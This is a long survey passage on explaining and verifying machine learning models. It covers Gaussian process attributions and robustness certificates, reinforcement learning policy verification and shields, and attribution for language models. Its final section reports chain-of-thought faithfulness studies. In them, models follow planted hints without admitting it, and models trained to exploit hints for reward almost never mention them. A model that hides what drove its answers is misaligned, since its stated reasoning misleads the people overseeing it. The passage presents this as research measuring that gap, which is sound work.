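The number of feature subsets doubles with every added feature, but some kernels remove the need to enumerate them. A FANOVA Gaussian process, named after the functional analysis of variance, represents f as a sum of components: a constant, one function for each feature, one for each pair, and so on up to all the features together. Every component except the constant averages to zero over the inputs, and the components are uncorrelated, so an effect cannot shift from one to another.

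*Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of a set of features as the sum of all components that use only those features. Shapley's formula then splits each component equally among its features. If x1 alone contributes 0.3, x2 contributes 0.1 and their interaction contributes 0.2, the attribution is 0.4 for x1 and 0.2 for x2.

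There are still 2^d components for d features. But the kernel of each interaction is a product of one-feature kernels, and sums of products have shortcuts. For three numbers,

ab + ac + bc = ½[(a + b + c)² − (a² + b² + c²)].

Newton's identities extend this to products of any size. With n training examples and d features, the method computes the exact mean and variance of the attributions in time proportional to n·d². Mohammadi and colleagues timed it against a direct calculation of the means alone. At 22 features, their method took 0.62 seconds and the direct calculation took more than 2,600 seconds. At 25 features, the direct calculation did not finish in five hours. The new method took a few seconds for 100 features.

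"Exact" again refers to a particular value function, which agrees with the one in GP-SHAP if the features are independent but can differ if they are correlated. The user also has to train a model with this kind of kernel.

Because the attributions are jointly normal, a program can sample them to estimate the probability that one feature matters more than another. Mohammadi and colleagues did this for a model of buildings' energy needs, in which two features had similar average attributions but very different uncertainty. A lender could use the same calculation to avoid naming one feature as the main reason for a rejection when two are nearly tied. The calculation would not account for changes in the ranking caused by choosing a different kernel.

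### Bounding a prediction over a region

Patanè, Blaas and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes*, prove that a Gaussian process's decision stays the same for every input in a region T. In a two-class classifier, f is a hidden score that a second function converts into a probability. The distribution of f after training is then no longer normal, so software replaces it with a normal approximation, and the certificate applies to the approximate model. If the second function is Φ(λf), where Φ is again the normal distribution function, the probability of the first class is

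π(x) = Φ( mean(x) / √(1/λ² + variance(x)) ).

The algorithm finds the minimum of π over T by branch and bound, as neural network verifiers do:

1. Start with T as the only box.
2. Take the box with the lowest bound so far. For each training example, enclose the kernel between two straight lines. For the squared-exponential kernel, these are lines in the squared distance to the example.
3. Combine the lines to bound the mean over the box. Bound the variance from above with a convex quadratic program and from below with a series of linear programs.
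4. Put the lowest mean into the formula for π, together with the highest variance if that mean is positive or the lowest variance if it is negative. The result is a lower bound on π in the box.
5. Calculate π at a few points in the box. The true minimum cannot be higher than any of these values.
6. If the gap between the two bounds is larger than a chosen tolerance, cut the box in half along a randomly chosen input. Repeat until the gap for the whole of T is within the tolerance.

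The same method, with the directions reversed, finds the maximum. If the minimum is above one half, the model assigns every input in T to the first class.

In the one-observation example, let T be the interval from 0.5 to 1, and let λ be so large that π is the probability that f is positive. Across T, the mean falls from 0.88 to 0.61 and the variance rises from 0.22 to 0.63. This probability is therefore lowest at x = 1, where it is Φ(0.607/√0.632), or about 0.777.

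The algorithm estimates this answer using straight-line bounds, which are slightly loose. Over the whole interval, they give a mean of at least 0.594 and a variance of at most 0.647, so the probability is at least 0.770. Evaluating the model at x = 1 shows that the minimum probability is at most 0.777. The search would stop there with a tolerance of 0.01, but with a tolerance of 0.005 the algorithm splits the interval at 0.75. The lower bound is then 0.775 on the right half and about 0.87 on the left, so one split is enough.

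With two classes and a threshold of one half, the label depends only on the sign of the mean. The variance bounds are needed to certify how confident the prediction is. For regression, Patanè and colleagues certify only that the mean stays within a given distance of its starting value, which is much faster but ignores the variance. In the one-observation example, the mean is almost exactly 0 everywhere between x = 5 and x = 6, so this method would certify the prediction as extremely stable there, even though the data provide almost no information about f in that range.

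### Finite convergence and exponential cost

Patanè and colleagues prove that the algorithm finishes for any tolerance above zero. As a box shrinks, the straight lines approach the kernel, and the bounds on the mean, the variance and π approach the true values. The gap is therefore within the tolerance once the boxes are small enough, and a finite number of boxes of that size cover T. A user can also stop early, because the bounds are valid at every step. However, if the true minimum differs from one half by no more than the tolerance, the result may not show whether the label can change.

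The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs that vary. Halving each input's range once produces 2,048 boxes for 11 inputs and about 10^59 for the 196 pixels of a small image. Each box also requires solving a quadratic program for the variance, which has about 13,000 variables when there are 1,000 training examples and 11 inputs. The time to solve it grows with the cube of the number of variables. The solvers are also part of the trusted base.

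The experiments were correspondingly small. The table describes the two-class tasks.

| Task | Inputs to the model | Inputs allowed to vary | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 2 | 2 | 98% |
| Spam detection | 11, selected from 57 | 11 | 93% |
| Handwritten 3s and 8s | 196 pixels | selected pixels, 10 in the examples shown | 98% |
| T-shirts and shirts | 196 pixels | selected pixels, 10 in the examples shown | 90% |

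### Robustness and the quality of the approximation

Patanè and colleagues compared their bounds with a standard attack that follows the model's gradient to find an input with a different label. They examined one test point from each task. The attack found no such input for the synthetic point or the digit, although the bounds proved that some existed. Near the synthetic point, the gradient led away from the decision boundary, so allowing larger changes to the input did not help the attack.

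They then measured robustness on 50 test points per task, as the difference between the highest and lowest π in a small region, and compared two ways of making the normal approximation. The Laplace approximation matches the true distribution near its peak, while expectation propagation adjusts the mean and variance to fit more of the distribution and is usually more accurate. Models trained with expectation propagation were more robust on all four tasks, and about five times as robust on the synthetic data and the digits. Optimising the kernel's settings for longer also improved robustness.

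Patanè and colleagues conclude that Gaussian processes become more robust as the approximation improves, whereas more accurate neural networks are reportedly often less robust. Their evidence suggests this, but they did not measure the quality of each approximation directly. Flat predictions also score well on their robustness measure, so a useless model that always predicted 50 percent would get a perfect score.

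The link is weaker for sparse Gaussian processes, which save time by summarising the training data with a smaller set of points. More training data generally improved robustness for two of three sparse methods, but for the third it slightly reduced robustness on digits. Sparse models are also quicker to certify, because the algorithm needs bounds only for the summary points.

The same bounds can serve as an explanation. Patanè and colleagues measured how the highest and lowest π change when one feature moves up or down by a given amount. On the synthetic data, LIME's linear approximation gave the wrong direction for both features. The new measure agreed with LIME for small movements but gave the correct overall direction for larger ones. On images, they changed the pixels each method ranked most important. It sometimes took more than three times as many changes to alter the label with LIME's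 ranking as with the new one, so a user relying on LIME would have thought the model more robust than it was.

### Bounds that avoid the search

Maeshima and Otsuka (2024), in *Robustness Bounds on the Successful Adversarial Examples*, bound the chance that an altered input gets the wrong label without dividing up the region. Their formula uses only the kernel and the nearest pair of training examples with different labels, so they could apply it to photographs with 150,528 input values each.

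The theorem assumes that the rest of the training data has little effect on the prediction, within an allowance ε. Maeshima and Otsuka set ε to zero in their experiments, and the bound did not hold for some of the photographs. They also moved each photograph only towards its nearest neighbour in the other class, which does not test every direction an attacker could choose. The method handles far larger inputs than branch and bound, but its guarantee depends on an assumption that can fail on real data.

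### From the model to the true function

All these certificates describe the fitted model. A claim about the true function, such as how a machine will respond to a control signal, needs a bound on the model's error. Such bounds typically state that, with high probability, the true function stays within β standard deviations of the model's predicted mean at every input. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) explains that β depends on quantities that are usually unknown, so engineers typically choose it by rule of thumb.

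One of these quantities is the function's norm, a number that is large if the function is large or varies quickly by the kernel's standards. For noise-free data, if the norm is at most B, the error at x is at most

√(B² − yᵀK⁻¹y) · √variance(x).

In the one-observation example, yᵀK⁻¹y is 1. If B is 1.2, the error at x = 1 is at most 0.53, which is less than the mean of 0.61, so the true function must be positive there. If B is 1.5, the error could be as large as 0.89, which exceeds the mean, so the proof fails. The user cannot determine from a single observation which value of B is right.

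Error bounds also depend on assumptions about noise. *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise* (2024) assumes that noise never exceeds a known limit, instead of assuming normally distributed noise, which can be arbitrarily large. It separates the error that would remain with perfect measurements from the error due to noise, and derives tighter bounds than earlier work, including some that hold with certainty. The bounds hold for any noise variance the user enters in the Gaussian process formulas, so the user can pick the value that gives the tightest bound, but the limit on the real noise must be correct.

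## Explaining and verifying reinforcement learning policies

### States, actions and rewards

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions, such as when a car should brake. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. Researchers describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process, which, as Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, has four parts:

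- a set of states s
- a set of actions a
- a transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- a reward function R(s, a), the immediate reward for taking action a in state s.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent looks for the policy π with the highest expected total reward, usually with each reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where γ is at most 1. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected total from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. The state value V(s) is the expected total from following π starting in s.

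This section uses the example of a car approaching an obstacle. The state is the car's distance d to the obstacle in metres and its speed v in metres per second. Every second, the policy changes v by 1 (accelerate), 0 (keep the speed) or −1 (brake). The car then moves v metres closer, and it crashes when d reaches 0.

Suppose the car is 10 metres away and its speed is 4. If it brakes every second, the distance falls to 7, 5 and then 4 metres, where the car stops. If it keeps its speed for one second and then brakes, the distance falls to 6, 3, 1 and then 0. Keeping the speed causes no crash in the next second, but it makes a later crash unavoidable.

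### How errors accumulate

A reinforcement learning policy's actions determine which states it reaches, so one unusual action can take it to states that nobody tested. This differs from classification, where the answer to one input does not usually affect which input comes next.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how errors can compound in a policy trained to imitate an expert. If the policy errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits, it can make up to T²ε mistakes in T steps. With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, the policy would average 0.1 mistakes per run if its errors were independent, but about 4.9 if it erred at every step after its first mistake.

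Errors can grow even faster when actions are continuous, such as the force a motor applies. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that an imitator's error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system that damps out disturbances by itself. The result applies to smooth, deterministic imitators that learn only from recorded demonstrations and do not know the system's dynamics. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states avoid the problem. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies another remedy, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time.

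Reinforcement learning reduces this problem because the agent trains in states that its own actions produce. But a copy of the finished policy, such as a simpler model meant to explain it, learns by imitation, so its behaviour can drift away from the original's.

### Explaining what a policy does

Saliency methods apply feature attribution to a policy's observations. For example, one can treat the policy as a classifier whose label is the action and use LIME or SHAP. For the car, such a method might show that distance and speed both mattered, but it would not show that keeping the speed leads to a crash four seconds later. The result would also depend on the choice of baseline, as with other attributions.

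An explanation by reward shows the expected consequences of each action. The developer splits the reward into parts and calculates a separate action value for each. Suppose that the car earns 1 point per metre and loses 100 for a crash, with no discounting, and that it brakes after its first action. At a distance of 10 metres, keeping its speed is worth 10 points for progress and −100 for the crash, while braking is worth 6 and 0. The explanation is that braking gives up four metres of progress to avoid a crash. In practice the agent learns its action values from experience, so the explanation will underestimate a danger if those values do.

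Policy summaries show people a few important states or short sequences. One way to choose the states is to look for a large gap between the best and worst action values. In the example, the gap between braking and keeping the speed is 96 points, but it would be small on an empty road. A summary can give someone a quick impression of a policy, but little information about the states it leaves out. If the action values don't reflect a danger, that danger won't make a state look more important.

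Counterfactual explanations also work for policies. If the car keeps its speed whenever that is safe, it would have kept its speed had the obstacle been 11 metres away instead of 10. Saulières reports that such explanations are under-represented in research on reinforcement learning.

### Extracting a decision tree with VIPER

Another approach is to replace the neural network with a decision tree that behaves similarly. VIPER, an algorithm from Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, builds on DAgger, the method that Ross and colleagues proposed for limiting accumulated errors:

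1. Run the neural policy for several episodes and record the states it visits and its actions.
2. Draw a training set from these records, picking each state with probability proportional to V(s) − min Q(s, a), the loss from taking the worst action there.
3. Train a decision tree to predict the neural policy's action.
4. Run the tree for several episodes. For each state it reaches, record the action that the neural policy would have taken.
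5. Add these records to the earlier ones and return to step 2. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best in validation.

Step 4 trains the tree to act in states it would reach only through its own mistakes. Step 2 focuses the training on states where mistakes greatly reduce the reward. Agreement with the original policy can be a poor guide to performance. In a task constructed by Bastani and colleagues, a policy that matches the original everywhere except at one crucial turn earns no reward, while another that disagrees with it almost everywhere earns nearly the full reward.

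VIPER produced a 769-node tree that played the video game Pong perfectly, using seven numbers that describe the ball and paddle instead of the screen image. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. Three nodes were enough for cart-pole, in which a moving cart balances a pole. The tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and earned slightly less reward than the network (4,014 against 4,189).

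A person can read a decision tree with three nodes but not one with 9,757. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees do not make the best possible trade-off between size and performance. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) reports that the extracted policy performs poorly when a tree cannot approximate the original policy well.

Even a decision tree with a perfect score may behave differently from the network it was distilled from. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a tree kept a pendulum upright for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test episodes. But it switched rapidly between a few fixed levels of force, while the network varied the force smoothly. The tree therefore doesn't accurately describe how the network moves the cart.

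### Which policy the proof covers

A decision tree is usually much easier to verify than a network, but a proof about the tree does not cover the network it was extracted from. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified version of Pong, in which the ball bounces off three walls and the player must keep it from passing the paddle. The tree got a perfect score in tests, but an SMT solver found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it.

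Adding one node to the tree or making the paddle slightly longer fixed the fault. After either change, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses, given the game's exact rules and a minimum vertical speed for the ball. The original network did not fail on this counterexample, but Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it failed on others. A user therefore gets the benefit of the proof only by deploying the repaired tree.

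Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, instead try to transfer results from trees to the original networks. Their policies control simulated drones that exchange messages while searching a grid for targets. The trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9 percent of the time. If a tree and a network disagree with probability ε, and an episode has H steps, their worst-case bound is

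P(network fails) ≤ P(tree fails) + H·ε.

With a failure probability of 0.003 for the trees, ε = 0.021 and H = 200, the right-hand side is about 4.2. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative.

Farooq and Iqbal therefore ran the networks in 10,000 simulated episodes. Collisions occurred in 0.2 percent of them, close to the 0.3 percent calculated for the trees. This is useful statistical evidence about the networks, but it comes from the simulation and would be just as strong without the trees.

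### Checking one decision at a time

Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, use a robot that navigates around obstacles to explain the main kinds of verification. The robot measures distances with a laser scanner, and its network scores three actions: forward (y0), left (y1) and right (y2). It takes the action with the highest score. When an obstacle is directly ahead, the robot must not move forward, even if the sensor readings are slightly wrong. The one-step specification is

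for all x in X, max(y1, y2) > y0

where X is a box around the readings for an obstacle straight ahead.

This property has the same form as local robustness for a classifier, so the verifiers used for ACAS Xu can check it. A verifier takes the network, X and the condition on the network's outputs. It needs no model of the environment, but it proves only that the robot will not choose "forward" in X. Turning left might still take the robot into a wall. For the car, a user could require braking at 10 metres and speed 4, but would first have to work out that braking is necessary.

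One-step checks are particularly quick for decision-tree policies. Bastani and colleagues computed how much each of five Pong states could change before the tree chose a different action. This took just under three seconds per state. For a neural policy, the verifier Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

Some programs map all the states in which a policy chooses a forbidden action, so developers know where to retrain it. For an aircraft collision-avoidance network, Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while a sampling method found 90.5 percent of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06 percent.

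### Following every possible path

The multi-step version of the obstacle specification requires that, from every starting state in a set X0, the robot never reaches a collision state. A reachability tool tries to prove this by following all the paths at once:

1. Start with X0.
2. Compute limits on the policy's actions over the current set of states.
3. Use a model of the environment to compute a set that contains every possible next state.
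4. Check whether this set overlaps the unsafe states. If not, return to step 2.

If no set overlaps the unsafe states, the policy is safe from every state in X0 for as many steps as the tool has computed. The proof requires equations for the environment, with limits on any disturbance. It does not cover conditions omitted from this model, such as a strong wind or worn brakes.

The computed sets are larger than the true ones, as the bounds on a single network are, but here each step also starts from the previous step's oversized set. Suppose each step changes the state x to x + u, and the policy chooses u = −0.5x. The true next state is 0.5x, so a state that starts between −1 and 1 is within 0.001 of zero after ten steps. A tool that keeps separate limits for x and u does not account for their always having opposite signs. It adds a range of −1 to 1 to a range of −0.5 to 0.5 and gets −1.5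 to 1.5 for the next state. After ten steps, its limits are about −58 and 58.

Linear relaxation and input splitting help here too, but they take more computation. Policies with memory are even harder to verify, because the analysis must also cover every internal state that past observations could have produced. Marzari and colleagues note that existing methods may include internal states that could never occur, which can lead to false counterexamples.

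### The 2026 competition for neural controllers

ARCH-COMP is an annual comparison of tools that verify controllers together with the systems they control. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the neural network category, which had 12 benchmarks and four tools: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. CROWN-Reach extends α,β-CROWN, which won the competition for verifying networks on their own. The organisers do not rank the tools in ARCH-COMP.

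The table combines the results of CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach. An outcome appears as proved if at least one of them proved it.

| Benchmark | Requirement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Keep a safe distance for 5 s after the car ahead brakes | Proved |
| Cart on a spring, 3 controllers | Stay within limits for 20 s, or reach a target within 5 s | All proved |
| Steered vehicle | Reach a target within 10 s | Proved |
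| Vertical aircraft collision avoidance, 8 cases | Avoid a near-collision for 10 steps | 3 proved, 5 counterexamples |
| Single pendulum | Keep the angle within limits from 0.5 to 1 s | Proved |
| Double pendulum, 2 controllers | Stay within limits for up to 1 s | 1 proved, 1 counterexample |
| Airplane | Stay within limits for 2 s | Counterexample |
| Rotating rigid body | Avoid an unsafe set for 3 s | Proved |
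| Quadrotor | Settle near a target altitude within 5 s | Proved |
| Spacecraft docking | Obey a speed limit that depends on distance, for 40 s | Not settled |
| Navigation, 2 controllers | Avoid an obstacle for 6 s, then be at the goal | Both proved |
| Cart-pole | Hold the pole almost still from 8 to 10 s | Proved only for a smaller starting set |

The networks had at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Many of the controllers learned by imitating another controller, and Sasaki and colleagues mention reinforcement learning only for docking and navigation. The results are therefore better evidence about neural controllers in general than about reinforcement learning policies.

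The navigation task is a concrete version of the obstacle example. One controller was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other was trained on whole sets of nearby states to make it less sensitive to small changes. CORA verified the ordinary controller in 412 seconds and the set-trained one in 2.3 seconds. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting region into 640 pieces for the ordinary controller but only 25 for the set-trained one. JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained controller. How a developer trains a policy can therefore determine whether a proof is practical.

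The docking controller looked stable in simulations, but CORA's reachable sets grew too large to be useful. JuliaReach proved the property only after halving the range of starting velocities. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit. Cart-pole is difficult partly because the controller acts 50 times a second, so errors can grow over 500 steps in ten seconds.

Other results show how much a proof depends on the model of the system. In the aircraft benchmark, the pilot can respond to an advisory with different accelerations, but the analyses covered only fixed ways of choosing one. For an initial vertical speed of −22.5 feet per second, the aircraft avoided a near-collision if the pilot always chose the middle acceleration, but not if the pilot always chose the one that brought it closer to the other aircraft. In the single pendulum, the controller was safe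 when it updated its action every 0.05 seconds. The same controller violated the requirement in the analysis with the fourth tool, immrax, which models updates as continuous.

### Temporal logic and model checking

Some requirements concern the order or timing of events, such as "after finding a target, a drone eventually tells another drone". Temporal logic expresses them with operators such as □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually". Its probabilistic versions also limit the probability of such behavior, so P≤0.01[◇ collision] means the chance of ever colliding is at most 1 percent.

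A model checker takes a policy, a finite model of the environment and a formula. It calculates whether the formula holds for every path, or with what probability. For a collision within n steps, the calculation is

pₙ(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · pₙ₋₁(s′)

where p is 1 in any collision state and p₀ is 0 in all others. Suppose that the car's brakes fail in any given second with probability 0.1, leaving its speed unchanged. If it starts 8 metres away at speed 4 and always tries to brake, the formula gives a 28 percent chance of a crash. With perfect brakes, the chance is zero. Both answers are exact for their models.

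Model checkers can handle complicated requirements, but they need a finite model, and the number of states grows quickly. Marzari and colleagues write that tracking a formula's progress can make the model exponentially larger. Farooq and Iqbal checked their drones in pairs instead of building one enormous model of them all. Adding up the collision probabilities for each pair gives an upper bound on the probability of any collision. Checking took 52 minutes for five drones and almost four hours for seven.

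For five drones, 16 of 18 requirements held, including all five about safety. In one of the two failures, the drones captured every target in only 43.8 percent of episodes, below the required 50 percent. Each two-drone model used estimates of the other drones' behaviour from 1,000 simulated runs, so errors in those estimates affect the result. For seven drones, the calculated collision probability was at most 0.41 percent. Farooq and Iqbal estimate that the 21 pairs could together add as much as 1.68 percentage points of error. They say the total would stay below their 1 percent limit, but adding this error to the 0.41 percent gives about 2.1 percent.

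### Lyapunov and barrier functions

A certificate function can prove a property over an unlimited number of steps without computing each one. A Lyapunov function V assigns 0 to a target state and a positive number to every other state in a region. If V falls at every step, or continuously for a system in continuous time, then under standard conditions every path that starts in a suitable part of the region approaches the target. In the example where x becomes 0.5x, each step reduces V = x² to a quarter of its value, which proves the convergence that the loose intervals could not.

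Bastani and colleagues looked for a proof of stability for cart-pole and found that neither their network nor the decision tree extracted from it was stable, although both had perfect scores. A perfect score required only that the pole stay up, not that it come to rest. They then extracted a tree from a conventional controller designed for stability. For this tree, an optimisation program took 3.9 seconds to find a region from which the pole returns to rest. The region includes every state in which all four variables are within 0.03 of zero. The proof uses a polynomial approximation of the cart's physics.

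A barrier function B separates safe states from unsafe ones. It must meet three conditions:

- B is zero or less in every unsafe state.
- B is positive in every starting state.
- If B is positive, the policy's action leads to a state where B is still positive.

For the car with perfect brakes, one such function is

B = d − v(v − 1)/2.

B is the distance that would remain if the car braked until it stopped. Braking leaves B unchanged, keeping the current speed v lowers it by v, and accelerating lowers it by 2v + 1. At 10 metres and speed 4, B is 4, so keeping the speed would reduce it to 0 and violate the third condition. The car will never crash under a policy that keeps B above 0.

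To certify a neural policy, a verifier has to check the third condition for every state where B is positive. The condition concerns a single step, but it covers far more states than the small boxes in most robustness specifications. Checking it also requires a model of how each action changes the state. When researchers can't derive a suitable function by hand, they train a neural network to act as one. Marzari and colleagues note that this shifts the burden rather than removing it, because the new network must be verified too.

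### Shields

A shield is a program that blocks unsafe actions while the policy runs. The policy can be a network of any size, since the shield does not need to analyse it. Designers build the shield from a model of the environment, a safety requirement and a limit ε on risk.

Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of a state as the lowest probability of a safety violation that any policy could achieve from there. The risk of an action is then

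risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · risk(s′).

The shield allows every action with a risk of at most ε. If no action qualifies, it allows only the least risky one. With perfect brakes, ε = 0 and a speed of 4, the car's states fall into four categories:

| Distance | Category | What the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| 16 m or more | Safe | Any action |
| 7 to 15 m | Critical | Braking, and keeping the speed from 11 m |
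| 1 to 6 m | Dangerous | Only the least risky action, though a crash is unavoidable |
| 0 m or less | Unsafe | Nothing, because the car has crashed |

If the model is right and the car starts in a safe or critical state, it will never crash, however badly the network performs. But if the brakes sometimes fail, as before, the same shield would let the car reach 8 metres at speed 4, where the true chance of a crash is at least 28 percent.

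An ε above zero gives a weaker guarantee than it may seem to, because the risk of an action is calculated as if the agent did the safest thing afterwards, but the agent may take another risk on the next step. If each of 20 successive actions had an independent 5 percent chance of causing an accident, the chance of at least one accident would be 64 percent. Rieder and colleagues used ε = 0.075 in one experiment.

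Marzari and colleagues report that researchers have demonstrated shields mainly in small tasks with discrete states, because computing the risks requires a manageable model. Rieder and colleagues reduce the problem by modelling only the parts of the environment that matter for safety.

### Making shields understandable

A shield is usually a large table that lists the allowed actions for every state, which doesn't help someone understand why it blocked an action. Rieder and colleagues add explanations at three levels. For the car at 10 metres and speed 4, they might work as follows:

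1. A decision tree explains the category of the state: it is critical because the speed is 4 and the distance is between 7 and 15 metres.
2. A second tree explains which actions are allowed: only braking, because the distance is 10 metres or less.
3. A tree of possible futures shows why a blocked action is unsafe: keeping the speed leaves 6 metres, and braking from there leaves 3, 1 and then 0.

The first two trees match the shield exactly, so they do not have the faithfulness problem of an approximate copy. The third tree includes enough likely paths to an accident to show that the action's risk exceeds ε. In one example on a simulated frozen lake, the tree showed an 8 percent chance of falling into a hole, just over the 7.5 percent limit.

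Rieder and colleagues used the number of nodes to measure how understandable the explanations were. The table gives results for highway driving with two or three lanes, and for an aircraft taxiing along a centreline.

| Task | Shield as a table | Shield as one tree | Level 1 tree | Level 2 tree, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
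| 3 lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| 3 lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing, first version | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |

Much of the reduction comes from replacing the table with a tree of any kind. Splitting the explanation into levels helps most when speed varies and hardly at all in the simplest task. The small trees also rely partly on measurements that people supply, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle in a lane.

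Rieder and colleagues left testing the explanations on users to future work. A tree with 57 nodes is easier to inspect than a table with 232,216 entries, but there is no evidence yet that it helps an operator predict the shield's decisions or notice a mistake in its model. The explanations also cover only the shield, so when it allows several actions, they do not explain why the neural policy chose one of them.

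## Explaining what a language model says

A language model produces an answer through a series of predictions, much as a reinforcement learning policy produces a series of actions, so a full explanation of the answer has to account for the whole series. Researchers look for the reasons in the words of the prompt, the model's written reasoning, and the network's internal computation.

### Attributing an answer to the prompt

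Feature attribution needs a number to divide among the inputs. For a generated answer, a natural choice is the log-probability of the text that the model wrote. If x is the prompt and y1, …, yT are the tokens of the answer, this is

log p(y | x) = Σ log p(yt | x, y1, …, yt−1).

A program finds the value of a set of prompt words by removing the other words, keeping the answer fixed and recomputing the sum over the answer's tokens. Shapley's formula then works as before, with words as the players. The Shapley values for a sum equal the sum of the Shapley values for its terms, so a user can look at one output token or add up the results for a whole sentence.

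Removing one word at a time takes less computation than the Shapley calculation but fails when a prompt contains the same information twice. Suppose a prompt gives a patient's age twice and the model needs it only once. Removing either mention changes nothing, so both score zero. The Shapley calculation gives each mention half the credit because it also includes prompts from which the other mention is already missing.

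Computing exact Shapley values for a 20-word prompt requires about a million versions of the prompt. Treating a long prompt as ten sentences reduces this to 1,024, and sampling reduces it further but adds some noise. Each version takes one pass through the network, because a Transformer can score every token of an existing text at once.

Gradient methods need fewer passes. Integrated gradients with 50 points along the line from the baseline to the prompt takes 50 passes to explain the whole answer, though explaining each token of a 500-token answer separately would take 25,000. The line runs between the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, and most points on it don't correspond to any word. Deleting words also produces prompts unlike ordinary text, so the choice of baseline matters here as it did for the loan network.

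Keeping the answer fixed hides indirect effects. Suppose a user asks where the Eiffel Tower is, and the model answers "Paris" and then recommends a museum in Paris. Removing the words "Eiffel Tower" might lower the probability of the first "Paris" from 0.9 to 0.01 but hardly change the probability of the second, because the model can still predict it from the first. Yet without those words the model would probably not have mentioned Paris at all. Generating a new answer for every altered prompt can capture this effect, but it is much slower and requires a way to measure how similar two answers are.

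### Why attention weights are not enough

Attention weights look like a free explanation, since the model computes them anyway and software can draw them as lines between words. Atakishiyev and colleagues give the formula for self-attention as

Z = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V

where Q, K and V hold three lists of numbers for each token, called its query, key and value, and d is the length of a query. The softmax turns each row of QKᵀ/√d into positive weights that add up to 1, and multiplying by V averages the values under those weights.

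An attention weight shows how much of a value the model copies, not what the value contains. If one word has weight 0.9 and a value of 0.1 in the direction that affects the answer, it contributes 0.09. Another word with weight 0.1 and a value of 5 in that direction contributes 0.5, more than five times as much. Attention weights can't be negative, so they never show that a word counted against the answer.

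In later layers, the position of a word already holds information from other words, so a high weight on "bank" may reflect something the model copied there from "river". Between the attention layers, blocks of neurons called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) further transform the information at each position, and attention weights don't capture these changes.

### The hint test

Even a correct attribution shows only which words mattered, not what the model did with them. A chain of thought appears to describe exactly that, in ordinary language. To find out whether the description omits something important, researchers plant an influence that they control:

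1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the answer in the hint.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of these cases that pass step 4. Chen and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, measured it at only 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that they also found that rewarding correct answers in training improved faithfulness only modestly before the gains levelled off. When training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time. Reasoning models may still be more faithful than models without training in reasoning, which mentioned cues significantly less often in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning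 Models More Faithful?* (2025).

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained little of the difference. Two models, both with 32 billion parameters, scored 56.3 and 81.0 percent.

### How the scoring changes the result

Young scored the same responses in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer. In the second, a keyword search counted phrases such as "the professor believes" as acknowledgement, and a panel of three language models judged only the remaining cases. The overall rate was 69.7 percent by the first method and 82.6 percent by the second. The table leaves out the sixth kind of hint, which reordered the options and rarely changed an answer.

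| What the hint tells the model | Claude as judge | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags attached to the question give this as the key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

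The professor hint has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other. A model can mention the professor and then argue for the answer as if it had reached it independently. A keyword search counts such a response, but a judge looking for dependence on the hint does not. Young compared the two methods with each other but not with human labels, so the data cannot show which is more accurate.

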